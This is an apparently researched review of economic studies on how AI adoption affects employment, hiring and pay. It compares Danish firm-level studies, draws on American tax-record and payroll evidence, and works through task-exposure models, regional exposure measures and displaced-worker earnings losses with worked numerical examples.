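Relative to non-users, employment at firms that adopted AI was about 6% below its expected path after two years and 11% below it by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, where employment was about 15% below its expected path by late 2025. Employment at larger adopters stayed on its expected path. Adopters' employment in AI-exposed occupations was about 25% below its expected path, compared with 7% in other occupations, and the fall was sharper among young graduates.

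Adopters hired fewer people but did not lose more. The number of employees with less than two years at the firm was about 28 log points, or 24%, below its expected path. Average pay didn't change. Monthly records were essential because the same analysis of these firms' annual accounts had a margin of error running from −8% to +5%.

The gap doesn't show up in total Danish employment, because the firms that fell behind employ too few people. Adoption also accounts for only about a quarter of the job losses associated with AI exposure across industries. The rest arose because exposed industries contain more firms that were shrinking anyway. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, thinks the people whom adopters didn't hire found jobs elsewhere. If some found them at the comparison firms, the gap exaggerates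 the loss. For example, if adopters end up with three fewer workers per hundred and non-users with three more, the gap is about 6% even though nobody is out of work.

Bonin and colleagues think a firm's AI use and its staffing probably both follow from a wider strategy, and they don't claim that AI caused the gap. The bank made a bolder claim in its publicity. Xinhua quotes Krogstrup as saying that "the transformation we expected from AI has begun in Denmark". But *Nationalbanken* (Myllerup, 2026), an article in the business newspaper Børsen, reports that Krogstrup would not call the result a sign that AI had begun to take Danish jobs.

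### How the designs differ

| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of adoption | Workers say in late 2024 that their employer encourages chatbots | The firm reports using AI for the first time in 2023 |
| Occupations | 11 highly exposed ones | All, with separate results for exposed ones |
| Employer size | All sizes together | Separate results below and above 100 full-time equivalents |
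| Weighting | Each worker's answer counts once | Survey weights that make the sample represent firms (June 2026 version) |
| Comparison group | Workplaces without encouragement, including those that allow chatbots | Firms in the same industry that report no AI use |
| Period | January 2021 to December 2024 | 2021 to late 2025 |
| Earlier trends | Shown month by month; a second model gives adopters as a group their own trend | Each firm's 2021–2022 trend, extended to late 2025 |

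Neither team seems to have published a reply to the other. Humlum and Vestergaard's revision came out six months before the Nationalbank paper. The Nationalbank researchers presented an earlier version of their results at the Bank of England in June, and their slides, *Prompting Change* (2026), cite Humlum and Vestergaard only in a list of related work. The explanations for the disagreement are therefore inferred from the two studies' designs and are not findings of either team.

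### The extra year

The Nationalbank data run almost a year longer. That could explain why the gap reached 11%, but not why it was already 6% after two years. Humlum and Vestergaard's data cover nearly the same two years and rule out a change of more than about 2%.

The effects of AI could depend more on how long a firm has used it than on the date they are measured. Every adopter in the Nationalbank study had started by the end of 2023. Humlum and Vestergaard know which employers encouraged chatbots in late 2024 but not when the encouragement began, and many Danish employers had restricted ChatGPT at first.

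Suppose that adoption opens a gap of 3 log points a year. If half the workplaces that encourage AI use began doing so at the start of 2023 and half at the start of 2024, their average gap at the end of 2024 would be 4.5 log points, compared with 6 if all had begun at the start of 2023. The average gap would be below 2 log points only if the average start date were after April 2024. Late starts probably explain some of the disagreement between the studies, but they would have to be very common to explain most of it.

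### Different adopters

Encouraging chatbots may also be too weak a treatment to change employment, particularly when many people in the comparison group use them too. Encouragement raised the share of workers who had ever used a chatbot for work by 36 percentage points. If a workplace where everyone used chatbots shrank by 6% relative to one where nobody did, and the effect rose in line with use, Humlum and Vestergaard would measure a fall of only

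0.36 × 6% = 2.2%

which is close to the limit of what they can detect. But the Nationalbank study has a similar problem, since firms that report no AI use surely employ people who use chatbots unofficially. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no detectable fall at workplaces that combined encouragement with training and a company chatbot, where nearly everyone had used one.

The different results probably have little to do with one study relying on workers' answers and the other on firms'. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) used separate Danish surveys of firms and workers and found that their results on AI use matched closely.

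What the survey asks about may matter more. Pulito and colleagues found that firms with many science and engineering graduates were more likely to adopt machine learning and similar technologies, while firms with many graduates in other fields were more likely to adopt generative AI. The Nationalbank's definition covers both kinds of technology. A firm that told the government in 2023 that it already used AI may have been reorganising its work, unlike an employer that merely recommends ChatGPT. Hosseini and Lichtinger studied American firms that advertised for people to build AI into their work, and those firms also cut junior hiring.

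### Small firms and who counts most

The Nationalbank's gap comes entirely from small firms, so its size depends heavily on how much weight those firms get. Survey weights that represent the population of firms give small firms a large share of the total weight. Humlum and Vestergaard sampled workers, so a workplace with 50 respondents counts 50 times as much as a workplace with one.

In a hypothetical group of ten firms that adopt generative AI, seven have 40 employees each and three have 400 each. By late 2025, the small firms are 16 log points below their expected path, while the large firms are on theirs.

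| | Each firm counts equally | Each employee counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the small firms | 70% | 19% |
| Average gap in late 2025, log points | −11.2 | −3.0 |
| Average gap after two years, if it was −6 with firms counted equally | −6.0 | −1.6 |

A gap of 1.6 log points is within Humlum and Vestergaard's margin of error, so both studies could be right about total employment, one for the typical firm and the other for the typical worker's employer.

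The June slides cast some doubt on this explanation. They reported an average gap of about 8% over two years and the "same qualitative pattern" with larger firms weighted more heavily. That is hard to reconcile with September's finding that only small firms fell behind, unless the weighted gap followed the same pattern but was much smaller. When Bonin and colleagues reweighted the non-users to resemble adopters before 2023, the gap rose to about 14%. Estimates for much the same two years therefore range from 6% to 14%, depending a good deal on method.

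Humlum and Vestergaard split their employment results by occupation and by how much the employer invested in chatbots, but not by firm size. A split by firm size would be the most direct test.

Their sample also includes many employers that are unlikely to change staffing quickly because of AI. Teachers made up 24% of respondents, and by a rough count from the paper's tables, four in ten worked in the public sector. A school still needs a teacher in each classroom even if chatbots write the worksheets. The Nationalbank's sample appears to contain few such employers, since women make up 36% of its workers, compared with 50% at all Danish firms with at least ten employees.

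Humlum and Vestergaard's sampling method could also hide some job losses. They chose people who were working in the 11 occupations in June 2024. A workplace that had lost its last office clerk by then couldn't enter the sample as an employer of clerks, and one that had cut half its clerks would supply about half as many answers. This affects adopters and other workplaces alike, so it hides a gap between them only if adopters were more likely to shrink a lot. The Nationalbank results suggest they might have been. Among small firms, the fastest-growing adopters did as well as the fastest-growing non-users, and the gap appeared at the median and below.

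### The conflict over exposed jobs

Firm size explains much less of the difference in results for exposed occupations. In the Nationalbank study, even large firms that adopted AI shifted employment from exposed occupations to others, while their total headcount stayed on trend. Humlum and Vestergaard looked mainly at employment in exposed occupations, so they should have found such a shift at large employers, but they didn't.

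If the 25% gap in exposed occupations grew in proportion to the overall gap, it would have been around 14% after two years. That is seven times the largest change consistent with Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates. However, the public sector and chatbot use in the comparison group would shrink any effect they could measure.

The two studies conflict over headcount, but their results on hiring are easier to reconcile. The other study's estimates rule out changes in monthly hiring or separations of more than 0.5% of employment. The fall in hiring that the Nationalbank finds could easily be smaller than that, since a fall of just 0.25% of employment each month would leave a firm 6% smaller after two years than it would otherwise have been. The results for incumbents don't contradict the Nationalbank's finding either, because a firm can stop hiring without affecting anyone who already works there.

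A 14% fall would also be far larger than the time saved by chatbots could explain. Even marketing professionals who used them reported saving only about 6% of their hours. Firms may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, or the software they adopted may have done whole tasks without saving any individual worker's time. Something other than AI may also have caused the fall at the firms that adopted it in 2023.

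### Extending the growth of 2021 and 2022

Another possible explanation is the end of a boom. Denmark began 2021 in lockdown, and employment then grew quickly as the economy reopened. Extending a trend line fitted to 2021–2022 means assuming that each firm would have kept growing at the same rate until late 2025.

Bonin and colleagues write that adopters fell behind their path "significantly more than non-adopters do", which implies that non-adopters fell behind too. Subtracting the non-adopters' shortfall removes a slowdown that hit both groups equally, but not the difference that arises if adopters had a bigger boom earlier, as this invented example shows.

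| Log points | Growth per year, 2021–2022 | Growth per year, 2023–2024 | Growth expected over 2023–2024 | Actual growth over 2023–2024 | Distance from own path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 7 | 1 | 14 | 2 | −12 |
| Non-adopters | 4 | 1 | 8 | 2 | −6 |
| Difference | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | −6 |

From 2023 onward, the two groups grow at the same rate. A simple difference-in-differences comparison that starts at the end of 2022 therefore estimates no effect of AI, while the own-trend method estimates a loss of 6 log points. The own-trend estimate is right if the adopters would have kept growing 3 points faster without AI, and the simple estimate is right if their lead was temporary.

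A temporary lead of 3 points a year is quite plausible. The adopters in Kharazian and colleagues' payment data had a larger lead in the year before adoption, though they were American and mostly bought AI later than the Danish adopters.

The usual check for earlier trends is little help here. Adopters and non-adopters both followed their trend lines closely before 2023, but the researchers had fitted the lines to those same months. A line fitted to two years of data will run through the middle of that data whether or not the growth was going to last. An error in the slope appears only afterwards, as a gap that widens steadily. Bonin and colleagues describe their gap as widening "roughly linearly".

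Extrapolating past growth is least reliable for small firms. A firm that goes from 10 to 12 workers in a year has grown by 20%, and three more years at that rate would take it to almost 21 workers. If it stays at 12, it ends up 55 log points below its projected path, even though the projection rests on only two hires. This also happens at non-adopters, but if small firms tend to take up AI after an unusually good year, adopters would fall below their projected paths more often. That could also explain why the gap appears only at firms with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents.

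Some of the evidence fits an effect of AI better than the end of a boom. The researchers compared firms within detailed industries, so the reopening of restaurants can't distort a comparison between two law firms. The gap has also grown a little faster than an error in the assumed trend alone would explain, since a gap that grew steadily to 6% in two years would reach only about 9% by late 2025. The concentration in exposed occupations also suggests an effect of AI, unless adopters had expanded those jobs especially fast in 2021 and 2022. That can't be ruled out, because many firms were hiring software developers then.

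Humlum and Vestergaard's way of handling trends has the opposite weakness. Their second model estimates the adopters' trend from the whole period, including the years after ChatGPT, so the estimated trend includes part of any slowly growing effect. If a gap had grown steadily from zero to 6% by December 2024, the model's estimate for 2024 would be only about 3%. Their result on changes of occupation differs in a similar way, from 4% in the month-by-month estimates for December 2024 to 1.3% in the model with trends.

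However, the model would also give an estimated fall of about 3% in the boom example, where adopters stop growing 3 points a year faster than other firms. Humlum and Vestergaard found an employment effect close to zero, both with this model and in the month-by-month estimates. How the studies treat trends is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement by itself. The firms in the Nationalbank study must also have behaved differently from the workplaces that encouraged chatbots, either because AI changed them more or because their earlier growth was less likely to last.

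Several differences between the studies probably combine to explain their different results. Small private firms that adopted AI early probably did fall short of their earlier growth trend, and Humlum and Vestergaard's sample gives such firms little weight. How much of that shortfall is due to AI depends on whether the earlier growth would have continued without it. The large gap in exposed jobs is hard to explain without either an effect of AI or an earlier boom in those jobs.

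The register goes back to 2008, so researchers could test the own-trend method on years before generative AI. They could fit the 2023 adopters' paths to 2015 and 2016 and see where the firms stood at the end of 2019. If these firms had fallen behind similar non-adopters by then, the method would be producing gaps that AI couldn't have caused. Statistics Denmark holds both surveys, so it may also be possible to find employers that appear in both and run each team's method on them.

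## What happens to exposed workers' pay when their employer adopts AI?

Neither Danish team found a clear change in pay, and pay changed little in American payroll records. But average pay can stay level while some workers gain and others lose. Chequer and colleagues linked American firms' survey answers about AI to their employees' tax records. After a firm adopted AI, pay in the most exposed occupations grew 2% to 3% faster than other pay at the same firm. At firms that shrank, exposed workers' pay fell relative to their colleagues' pay. All these firms adopted AI in 2021 or 2022, mostly before generative AI.

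### From a tax form to an occupation

| Information | Source | What links it to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Annual pay, 2015 to 2023 | W-2 tax forms | The worker's taxpayer number |
| Employer | The same forms | The employer's tax number, which a Census Bureau file matches to a firm |
| When the firm adopted AI | 2023 Annual Business Survey | The firm's Census identifier |
| Occupation | American Community Survey | The worker's own answers to the survey |
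| Exposure of the occupation | AI projects described in online résumés | The occupation code |

Linking workers to their occupations loses the most data, because the household survey supplies an occupation for only about 16% of the tax forms. The comparison also needs workers with different levels of exposure at the same firm. Suppose 12% of the staff at a 50-person firm are highly exposed, the same share as in the study's sample. The researchers would know the occupations of about eight employees. There is a 36% chance (0.88^8) that none of the eight is highly exposed, which would make the firm unusable for the comparison. This would almost never happen at a firm with 500 employees, so the final sample of 900 firms probably leans towards large employers.

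The sample also contains few beginners. The researchers used each worker's last occupation recorded before 2020, so that AI adoption couldn't have influenced it, but someone who started a first job in 2021 has no such record. The average worker is 44 and earns $108,100 a year. The study therefore provides little evidence about the young workers whose employment fell most in other American studies.

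The exposure score also ranks some occupations oddly. Health-record technicians score highest and farmers third, while insurance underwriters, who assess risk, score zero. Some workers are probably in the wrong group, which would tend to make any difference in pay harder to detect.

### Comparing colleagues in the same year

In simplified form, the regression is

change in ln w(i,t) = a(i) + b(f,t) + β(k) × High(i) + ε(i,t)

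where w(i,t) is worker i's pay in year t. The term a(i) is the worker's usual pay growth, and b(f,t) is anything that affects everyone at firm f in that year. High(i) is 1 for people in roughly the most exposed tenth of occupations and 0 for their colleagues. The estimate β(k) is the extra pay growth of exposed workers k years after adoption.

Suppose an insurer adopts AI and that year gives its analysts 7% raises and its other staff 4%. In ordinary years, the analysts' raises are half a point higher than everyone else's. The estimated effect of AI on the analysts' raises, relative to other staff's, is 7 − 4 − 0.5 = 2.5 points. Any raise that AI brought to the insurer's whole staff would cancel out in the subtraction.

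In the real data, the estimated pay gains for exposed workers are about 2.0 log points in the first year and 1.6 in the next. These workers were no more likely than their colleagues to have a year of very low earnings, the study's proxy for a layoff, and they changed jobs slightly more often. The pay gains were larger in occupations whose employers do their own AI research, such as aerospace engineering.

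The average pay gain is hard to attribute to AI because every firm in the sample adopted it at about the same time. If economists and management analysts got unusually good raises all over the country in 2021, the extra pay would appear in the regression as an effect of AI. The usual remedy is to control for each occupation's national pay growth in each year, but that would leave no variation from which to estimate the average gain. Comparing these workers with people in the same occupations at firms that hadn't adopted AI would help.

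### Losses at firms that shrank

Chequer and colleagues then grouped firms by employment change. At firms that shrank, exposed workers' pay growth two years after adoption was 5.7 to 7.3 log points lower than expected from the pattern at other firms. Firms that expanded showed no significant difference. The loss is better established than the average gain because researchers can still estimate it after controlling for national pay growth in each occupation.

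An average gain can easily hide such losses. Take 100 invented exposed workers, of whom 85 work at firms that kept or added staff. Their pay grows 3.5 points faster than their colleagues' pay. For the 15 at shrinking firms, growth is 6.5 points lower than that, so they fall 3 points behind their colleagues. The average is

0.85 × 3.5 − 0.15 × 3 = 2.5 points

which is within the range that the study reports. Even if half the workers were at shrinking firms, the average would still be slightly positive.

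Among firms that used AI, those that said it had reduced their workforce employed 3% of the workers, and those that said it had increased their workforce employed 19%. Firms with 63% of the workers said they had adopted AI partly to automate tasks that people did, so most firms with that aim apparently hadn't cut jobs by the end of 2022.

It isn't clear that AI caused the losses at shrinking firms. A firm that loses a big customer may shrink and cut bonuses, which probably matter more to a well-paid analyst than to a receptionist. Annual pay also depends on how many months someone worked. If nine in a hundred exposed workers lost half a year's pay and the rest lost nothing, average pay growth would fall by 6.2 log points without any change in hourly pay.

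### The missing results for chatbots

The survey defined AI as making machines intelligent, which covers far more than software that writes text. A firm that adopted AI in 2021 might have used it to forecast demand or detect fraud. Chequer and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may not capture the effects of recent models.

They have linked tax forms for 2024 to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey to repeat the analysis for firms that use chatbots. They also plan to report separate results for firms that made no other changes when they adopted AI. These separate results would be especially useful because the gains so far were larger where employers developed AI themselves, which firms that buy chatbot subscriptions may not do. In July 2026, they were still waiting for the bureau's permission to publish the results, which had not appeared by early December.

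### Exposure in one task or in all of them

Two occupations can have the same average exposure but very different prospects. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast telephone operators, whom automatic switching displaced, with academic economists, who gain time for research when a tool files their expense reports.

Hampole and colleagues turn this idea into a model. AI gets cheaper or better at some of an occupation's tasks, and workers choose how to divide their time between tasks. Within a firm, the change in an occupation's employment is roughly

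change in ln N ≈ −A × m + B × C

where m is the average improvement in AI across the occupation's tasks and C is its variance, which measures how unevenly the improvement falls.

The size of A depends on two kinds of substitution. When AI gets cheaper, the firm uses more AI and less labour in each task. But the occupation's output also gets cheaper, so the firm uses more of it in place of other occupations' output. Average exposure reduces employment if the first effect is stronger. The size of B depends on how easily workers can shift effort to other tasks and how much those tasks still require a person.

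According to the paper, telemarketers and sales managers have similar average exposure to AI for customer service, but the sales managers' exposure is concentrated in fewer tasks. Suppose each job has two equally important tasks, and technology accounts for half the cost of each. With the values Hampole and colleagues use in their illustration, A is 0.143 and B is 0.207.

| Invented improvements in AI | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average, m | Variance, C | Employment, log points |
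|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −7.1 |
| Sales managers | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −2.0 |
| Telemarketers, improvement twice as large | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −14.3 |
| Sales managers, improvement twice as large | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +6.4 |

An improvement of 0.5 means the price of AI for that task falls by 50 log points, or 39%. In the second row, sales managers cut their time on the exposed task from half the day to about a quarter. Doubling the improvement doubles the loss from average exposure but quadruples the gain from concentration, which is why the last row is positive. The formula is an approximation that works best for small changes, so the last two rows are only rough.

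Pay and employment move together in this model. A firm that wants fewer telemarketers pays them less, and some of them choose other jobs. With the values used here, pay and employment change by the same percentage. Real employers seem to behave differently, since several studies described so far found fewer hires with little or no change in pay.

### What the estimates show

The employment estimates cover publicly traded American firms from 2014 to 2023. Firms choose whether to use AI, so the September 2025 revision also predicts each firm's AI use from the universities where it recruited in 2005–2009. For example, the bank BNY Mellon hired mainly from universities in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey, while its competitor State Street hired mainly from those in Massachusetts. If graduates of one group later went into AI work more often, the bank that recruited from that group should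 find it easier to adopt AI.

| Effect of one standard deviation more on an occupation's employment at a firm over five years | Actual AI use | Predicted AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure | −5.7% to −8.7% | −10.4% to −15.6% |
| Concentration of exposure | +1.3% to +1.9% | +7.5% to +9.1% |
| The firm's overall AI use | +10% to +11% | +20% |

All three effects have the expected sign, but their sizes depend on the method. An equal rise in concentration offsets about a fifth of the loss from higher average exposure when the estimates use actual AI use, and half or more when they use predicted use. Hampole and colleagues think the estimates based on actual use are too small because they measure each firm's exposure imprecisely, especially at firms with only a few AI projects. That is plausible, but how far workers can protect themselves by switching tasks remains uncertain.

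The balance also differs between occupations. In business and finance, average exposure reduced relative employment growth by 9.8 points over five years. Concentration offset 5.9 points of that and employers' growth offset 1.7, leaving a net effect of −2.2 points. The net effect was worse for food preparation workers, at −4.6 points. AI could do little of their work, but their employers rarely used AI and so grew more slowly. Legal occupations gained 7.6 points, partly because the AI of that period had little to do with legal work. Large language models can draft and review contracts, so there is little reason to expect that gain to last.

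### Can an occupation shrink while its workers' pay rises?

Three economists worked on both studies, which use the same kind of exposure score. Exposed occupations shrink as a share of the firm's jobs in one study, while exposed workers get larger raises in the other. One explanation is that the first study counts jobs while the second follows people who already had them. A bank that stops hiring analysts and gives its existing ones better tools will have fewer analysts, and may well pay them more. The studies also cover different periods. Employers were struggling to find staff in 2021 and 2022, which may have led them to share more of any gain with their workers.

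Freund and Mann find that workers who are strong in coordination tasks stay in their jobs and earn more as the work shifts towards those tasks. Pay also depends on how scarce the remaining skills are, as it did for accounting clerks. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI will change the value of expertise as well as the number of jobs.

New technology can also lower exposed workers' pay. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) used patents to identify earlier technologies that saved labour or augmented it, and American administrative records to follow workers' earnings. Labour-saving technologies were followed by lower earnings growth and more job losses for all kinds of workers. Augmenting technologies raised employment and total pay in the affected occupations, but older and highly paid workers already in them tended to lose earnings. In their model, this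 happens because those workers' skills are tied to an older technology. For instance, an experienced translator's skills might be worth less once newcomers can produce good drafts with AI.

### How the employer sets pay

When a firm becomes more productive, it can pay its workers more, but it may share the gains unequally or not at all. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, estimate that AI raised labour productivity at European adopters by 4% without reducing employment. Workers at these firms also earn more than workers elsewhere, but that may have been true before the firms adopted AI.

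In the model that Chequer and colleagues built to accompany their data, AI's effect on pay depends heavily on how pay is set. Suppose a worker produces $100 of output an hour without AI and $150 with it. If the worker always gets 60% of output, hourly pay rises from $60 to $90.

Now suppose that pay is 60% of what the firm would lose if the worker left. Before AI, the firm would lose the whole $100, so pay is again $60. After AI, the loss, and therefore pay, depends on what the AI could produce alone.

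| Output of AI alone, per hour | Output lost if the worker leaves | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $120 | $72 |
| $70 | $80 | $48 |

The worker and the AI together produce $150 in both rows, but in the second the worker takes a 20% pay cut. This kind of loss becomes more likely as AI gets better at working alone. The researchers' main simulations assume the first rule, so partial automation tends to raise pay in them. In one simulation, AI becomes a perfect substitute for workers' other skills, and much more of what new workers know becomes automatable. Average pay rises by 93%, but unemployment also rises, from 4.5% to 14.8%.

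### When workers have fewer places to go

Employers have less reason to share gains with workers who can't easily leave. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) studied American office-based industries such as finance, information and professional services. They compared occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure with those at the 10th. By 2025, median hourly pay in the more exposed occupations had fallen by 4.9% relative to the less exposed ones, with no detectable change in employment. By 2026, advertised pay was down by 8.7% and starting pay by 10.8%.

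Starting pay would normally change first, because employers can more easily offer new hires less than cut existing salaries. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious link between exposure and young new hires' starting pay in the ADP records. Those records show what firms paid, whereas most of the starting salaries in the other study are Revelio's estimates based on job title, location, seniority and employer. The starting pay figures therefore deserve less weight than the median pay figures, which come from a government survey.

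Azar and colleagues also found that exposed workers moved directly to another job less often. The yearly rate fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 29% of its level before ChatGPT, while moves into long spells without work didn't change. In exposed occupations, workers' decisions to leave also became less sensitive to pay. The researchers use this sensitivity to estimate how far pay falls short of what a worker produces:

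(output − pay) / pay = 1 / (2 × s)

where s is the percentage fall in departures when pay is 1% higher. Across their whole sample, s is 2.27, so a worker produces 22% more than the firm pays. If s fell to 1.8, the gap would widen to 28%. Someone who produces $50 an hour would then earn $39.13 instead of $40.97, a cut of 4.5%, without becoming any less productive. The researchers treat such calculations as illustrative, since employers also consider things like fairness and morale when they set pay.

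Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, argue that people blame technology for weak wage growth when the real cause is employers' excessive power. The two explanations may overlap, because AI could increase that power by leaving fewer other employers who want a worker's skills. But a general slump in office hiring would have much the same effect. Azar and colleagues account for shocks to each firm and city but have no data on which employers adopted AI.

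### Slow raises and missing workers

Raises may be late because many firms review pay only once a year. Delay doesn't fully explain the Danish results, though, because Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings even in occupations where pay is flexible. The possible raise was also small, since chatbot users saved only about 3% of their hours. The study's estimates rule out earnings effects above 2%, so they rule out users having received the full value of the time saved, but not half of it.

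Employers may not be planning to share much of any gains from AI with workers. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of how employers plan for AI in white-collar work, found a negligible effect on the wages they expected to pay. It cites earlier research in which workers received only part of the gains from their firms' patents, with large differences by tenure and rank.

Changes in who remains employed can also distort pay figures, even when researchers follow the same people. Suppose a firm has three exposed workers on the same salary. The next year, two get 5% raises and the third is out of work all year, earning nothing. Because zero has no logarithm, a regression on the growth of log pay leaves out the third worker and includes only the two raises, even though the group's total pay has fallen by 30%. The separate check for layoffs in the American tax study is important for this reason,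 and the same check for the shrinking firms alone would be useful.

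## Which groups and regions gain or fall behind?

Generative AI could change more jobs in well-paid office cities than in small towns, the reverse of earlier automation. Researchers mostly don't know whether it has caused employment or pay to diverge between places, because nearly all the regional figures are forecasts based on exposure to AI. There is good evidence on how AI use differs between men and women and between education levels, but much less on what has happened to these groups' jobs.

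### Where the exposed jobs are

Researchers usually calculate a region's exposure from its mix of occupations:

exposure of region r = Σ s(o,r) × x(o)

where s(o,r) is occupation o's share of jobs in the region and x(o) is the occupation's national exposure score. Suppose office jobs score 0.6 and all other jobs 0.2. A county where half the jobs are in offices scores 0.40, and one where 30% are scores 0.32.

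Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* applied the scores of Eloundou and colleagues to American counties and cities. In San Jose, 43% of workers could see AI change at least half their tasks, compared with 31% in Las Vegas. The average gap between highly urban and rural counties is smaller, at 35% versus 30%. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, instead scores cities by the skills in their job adverts. Its scores range from about 40 to 60 with an average of 44, so a few cities must score well above the rest.

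Exposed jobs also cluster within cities. In Beijing, they are concentrated in a few central business and technology districts. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) finds that the main clusters became denser between 2018 and 2024 despite the pandemic.

*The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) uses Anthropic's data on what people do with Claude and counts automating uses twice as heavily as augmenting ones. Massachusetts, New York, California and Washington, D.C. score between 13% and 17%, while Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota score 10% or 11%. These scores don't measure local AI use, because an accountant in rural Nevada gets the same score as one in Manhattan. If rural accountants use AI less, the true gap is wider.

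Muro and colleagues say their scores don't imply imminent job losses in the exposed places. Chanoi (2026) writes in *Navigating the research on AI’s impact on work* that such estimates in general "cannot replace analyses of what is actually happening".

Local data on adoption are scarcer. The Atlanta Fed's *The Geography of AI Demand in the Southeast* (2026) compares cities and counties using job adverts that ask for AI skills. In Europe, *From Exposure to Adoption* uses workers' survey answers from 2024, but only by country. The share who used generative AI at work ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg, and was generally higher in the north and west than in the south and east. In Romania and Portugal, even people in highly exposed occupations rarely used it, so a map of exposure would have predicted use there poorly. Exposed workers were much more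 likely to use AI in countries where many people work at a computer most of the day. Once the study accounted for that, a country's output per worker made practically no difference.

### What researchers have measured

The most direct regional evidence for the United States comes from ADP payroll records, which show that young people's employment in exposed jobs fell most in states where residents use Claude most. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found no sudden change in unemployment insurance claims in most states when ChatGPT came out. In a few states, including California, Washington and Alaska, computer and mathematical workers became more likely to claim benefits afterwards. The technology slump could explain the rise in California and Washington just as well as AI could, but neither obviously explains the rise in Alaska.

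Changes in official unemployment rates are also mixed. Of the 56 American metropolitan areas with at least a million people, 27 had lower unemployment in June 2026 than a year earlier and 26 had higher, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment rates down in 27 large metro areas, up in 26* (2026). These figures aren't broken down by AI use, and a city's rate can change for many reasons other than AI.

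There is more evidence on earlier kinds of AI. *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2024) compared American commuting zones, groups of counties where most people both live and work. It found that between 2010 and 2021, the share of people in work fell more in zones with higher AI adoption. Another commuting-zone study, by Bonfiglioli and colleagues, is described in Economic Policy's *AI adoption and jobs*. It estimates that AI lowered the employment rate by 0.6 percentage points in the average zone, with losses for all but high earners. At least the second study infers a zone's AI adoption from its industries, so a local firm that never used AI still counts towards its zone's adoption.

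The European survey covers changes in tasks but not in jobs or pay. Workers who used AI were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to say that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say it had created new ones. However, people whose jobs were already changing may have been the first to try AI. To get around this, the study compared the same broad occupations across countries, and it found no detectable effect of AI on tasks.

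Nobody seems to have published a comparison of employment or pay between European regions, or between rural and urban America, based on how much firms or workers there use generative AI.

### Why a region's average misleads

Suppose an insurer with its head office in Connecticut adopts AI and stops hiring at its claims centre in Iowa. If the head office answers the survey on AI use, the adoption is recorded in Connecticut, but the drop in hiring is recorded in Iowa. Anyone comparing the two states might wrongly conclude that AI protects jobs. The savings may go to shareholders and customers who live in neither state. Commuting causes a similar problem, because household surveys count people where they live and payroll records count them where they work.

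People also move, and new people arrive. The table follows an invented town that had 100 office workers in 2022, each earning $50,000.

| In 2026 | People | Pay of each |
|---|---|---|
| Original workers still employed in the town | 70 | $50,000 |
| Original workers employed in another city | 10 | $55,000 |
| Original workers without a job | 20 | 0 |
| Newcomers employed in the town | 30 | $60,000 |

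The town still has 100 office jobs, and their average pay has risen by 6% to $53,000. But the original 100 workers now earn an average of $40,500, 19% less than before. Conversely, if 30 workers had left for better jobs elsewhere and nobody had replaced them, the town would appear to be in decline even though those workers had gained.

In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied Chinese competition with American factories and found something close to the first case. They linked LEHD records to census and tax data and followed workers from 2000 to 2019. The table shows how zones that faced one standard deviation more competition differed from other zones.

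| Change since 2000, percentage points | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, relative to the working-age population in 2000 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs, relative to the same population | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Share of the current working-age population in work | −1.4 | just over −1 |

By 2019, the places hit hardest had more than replaced the jobs they lost, but a smaller share of their residents worked. Former factory workers there were less likely than those in other places to take jobs elsewhere, and more likely to end up in lower-paid work or none. Autor and colleagues report that the recovery came almost entirely from young adults and immigrants in their first American jobs. Regional totals alone would have suggested that the factory workers had moved into the new jobs.

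This pattern may not recur with AI. The workers most exposed to AI live mostly in large cities with many other employers, and they are better educated than the factory workers were. But a city's junior analysts could also lose their jobs while other people there are hired into different ones, and the city's employment rate wouldn't show what had happened to the analysts.

### Following workers after mass layoffs

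Economists have used linked records since the early 1990s to measure what losing a job costs. They look for employers that shed a large share of their staff at once, because a person dismissed alone may have been doing badly at work. They then pick out employees who had been there for several years, and compare their earnings with those of similar workers who kept their jobs. In simplified form, the loss k years after the layoff is

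loss(k) = (earnings of laid-off workers in year k − their earnings before) − (the same change for the comparison group)

Suppose laid-off workers and a comparison group both earned $50,000 before the layoff. Five years later, the laid-off workers earn $42,500 and the comparison group earns $55,000. The loss is the $12,500 difference, or 25% of earlier earnings, although the laid-off workers' own pay has fallen by only 15%.

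*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), the classic study by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, also found a loss of about 25% five years after workers left their jobs. It followed Pennsylvanians who had spent at least six years with an employer that then shrank sharply. Their earnings began to fall behind before they left, and even those who found jobs at similar firms lost a lot.

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records to add up men's earnings losses from losing a job over 20 years, giving less weight to later years. Men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6% lost 1.4 years of earnings, compared with 2.8 years when it was above 8%. For someone earning $50,000 a year, those losses would be $70,000 and $140,000.

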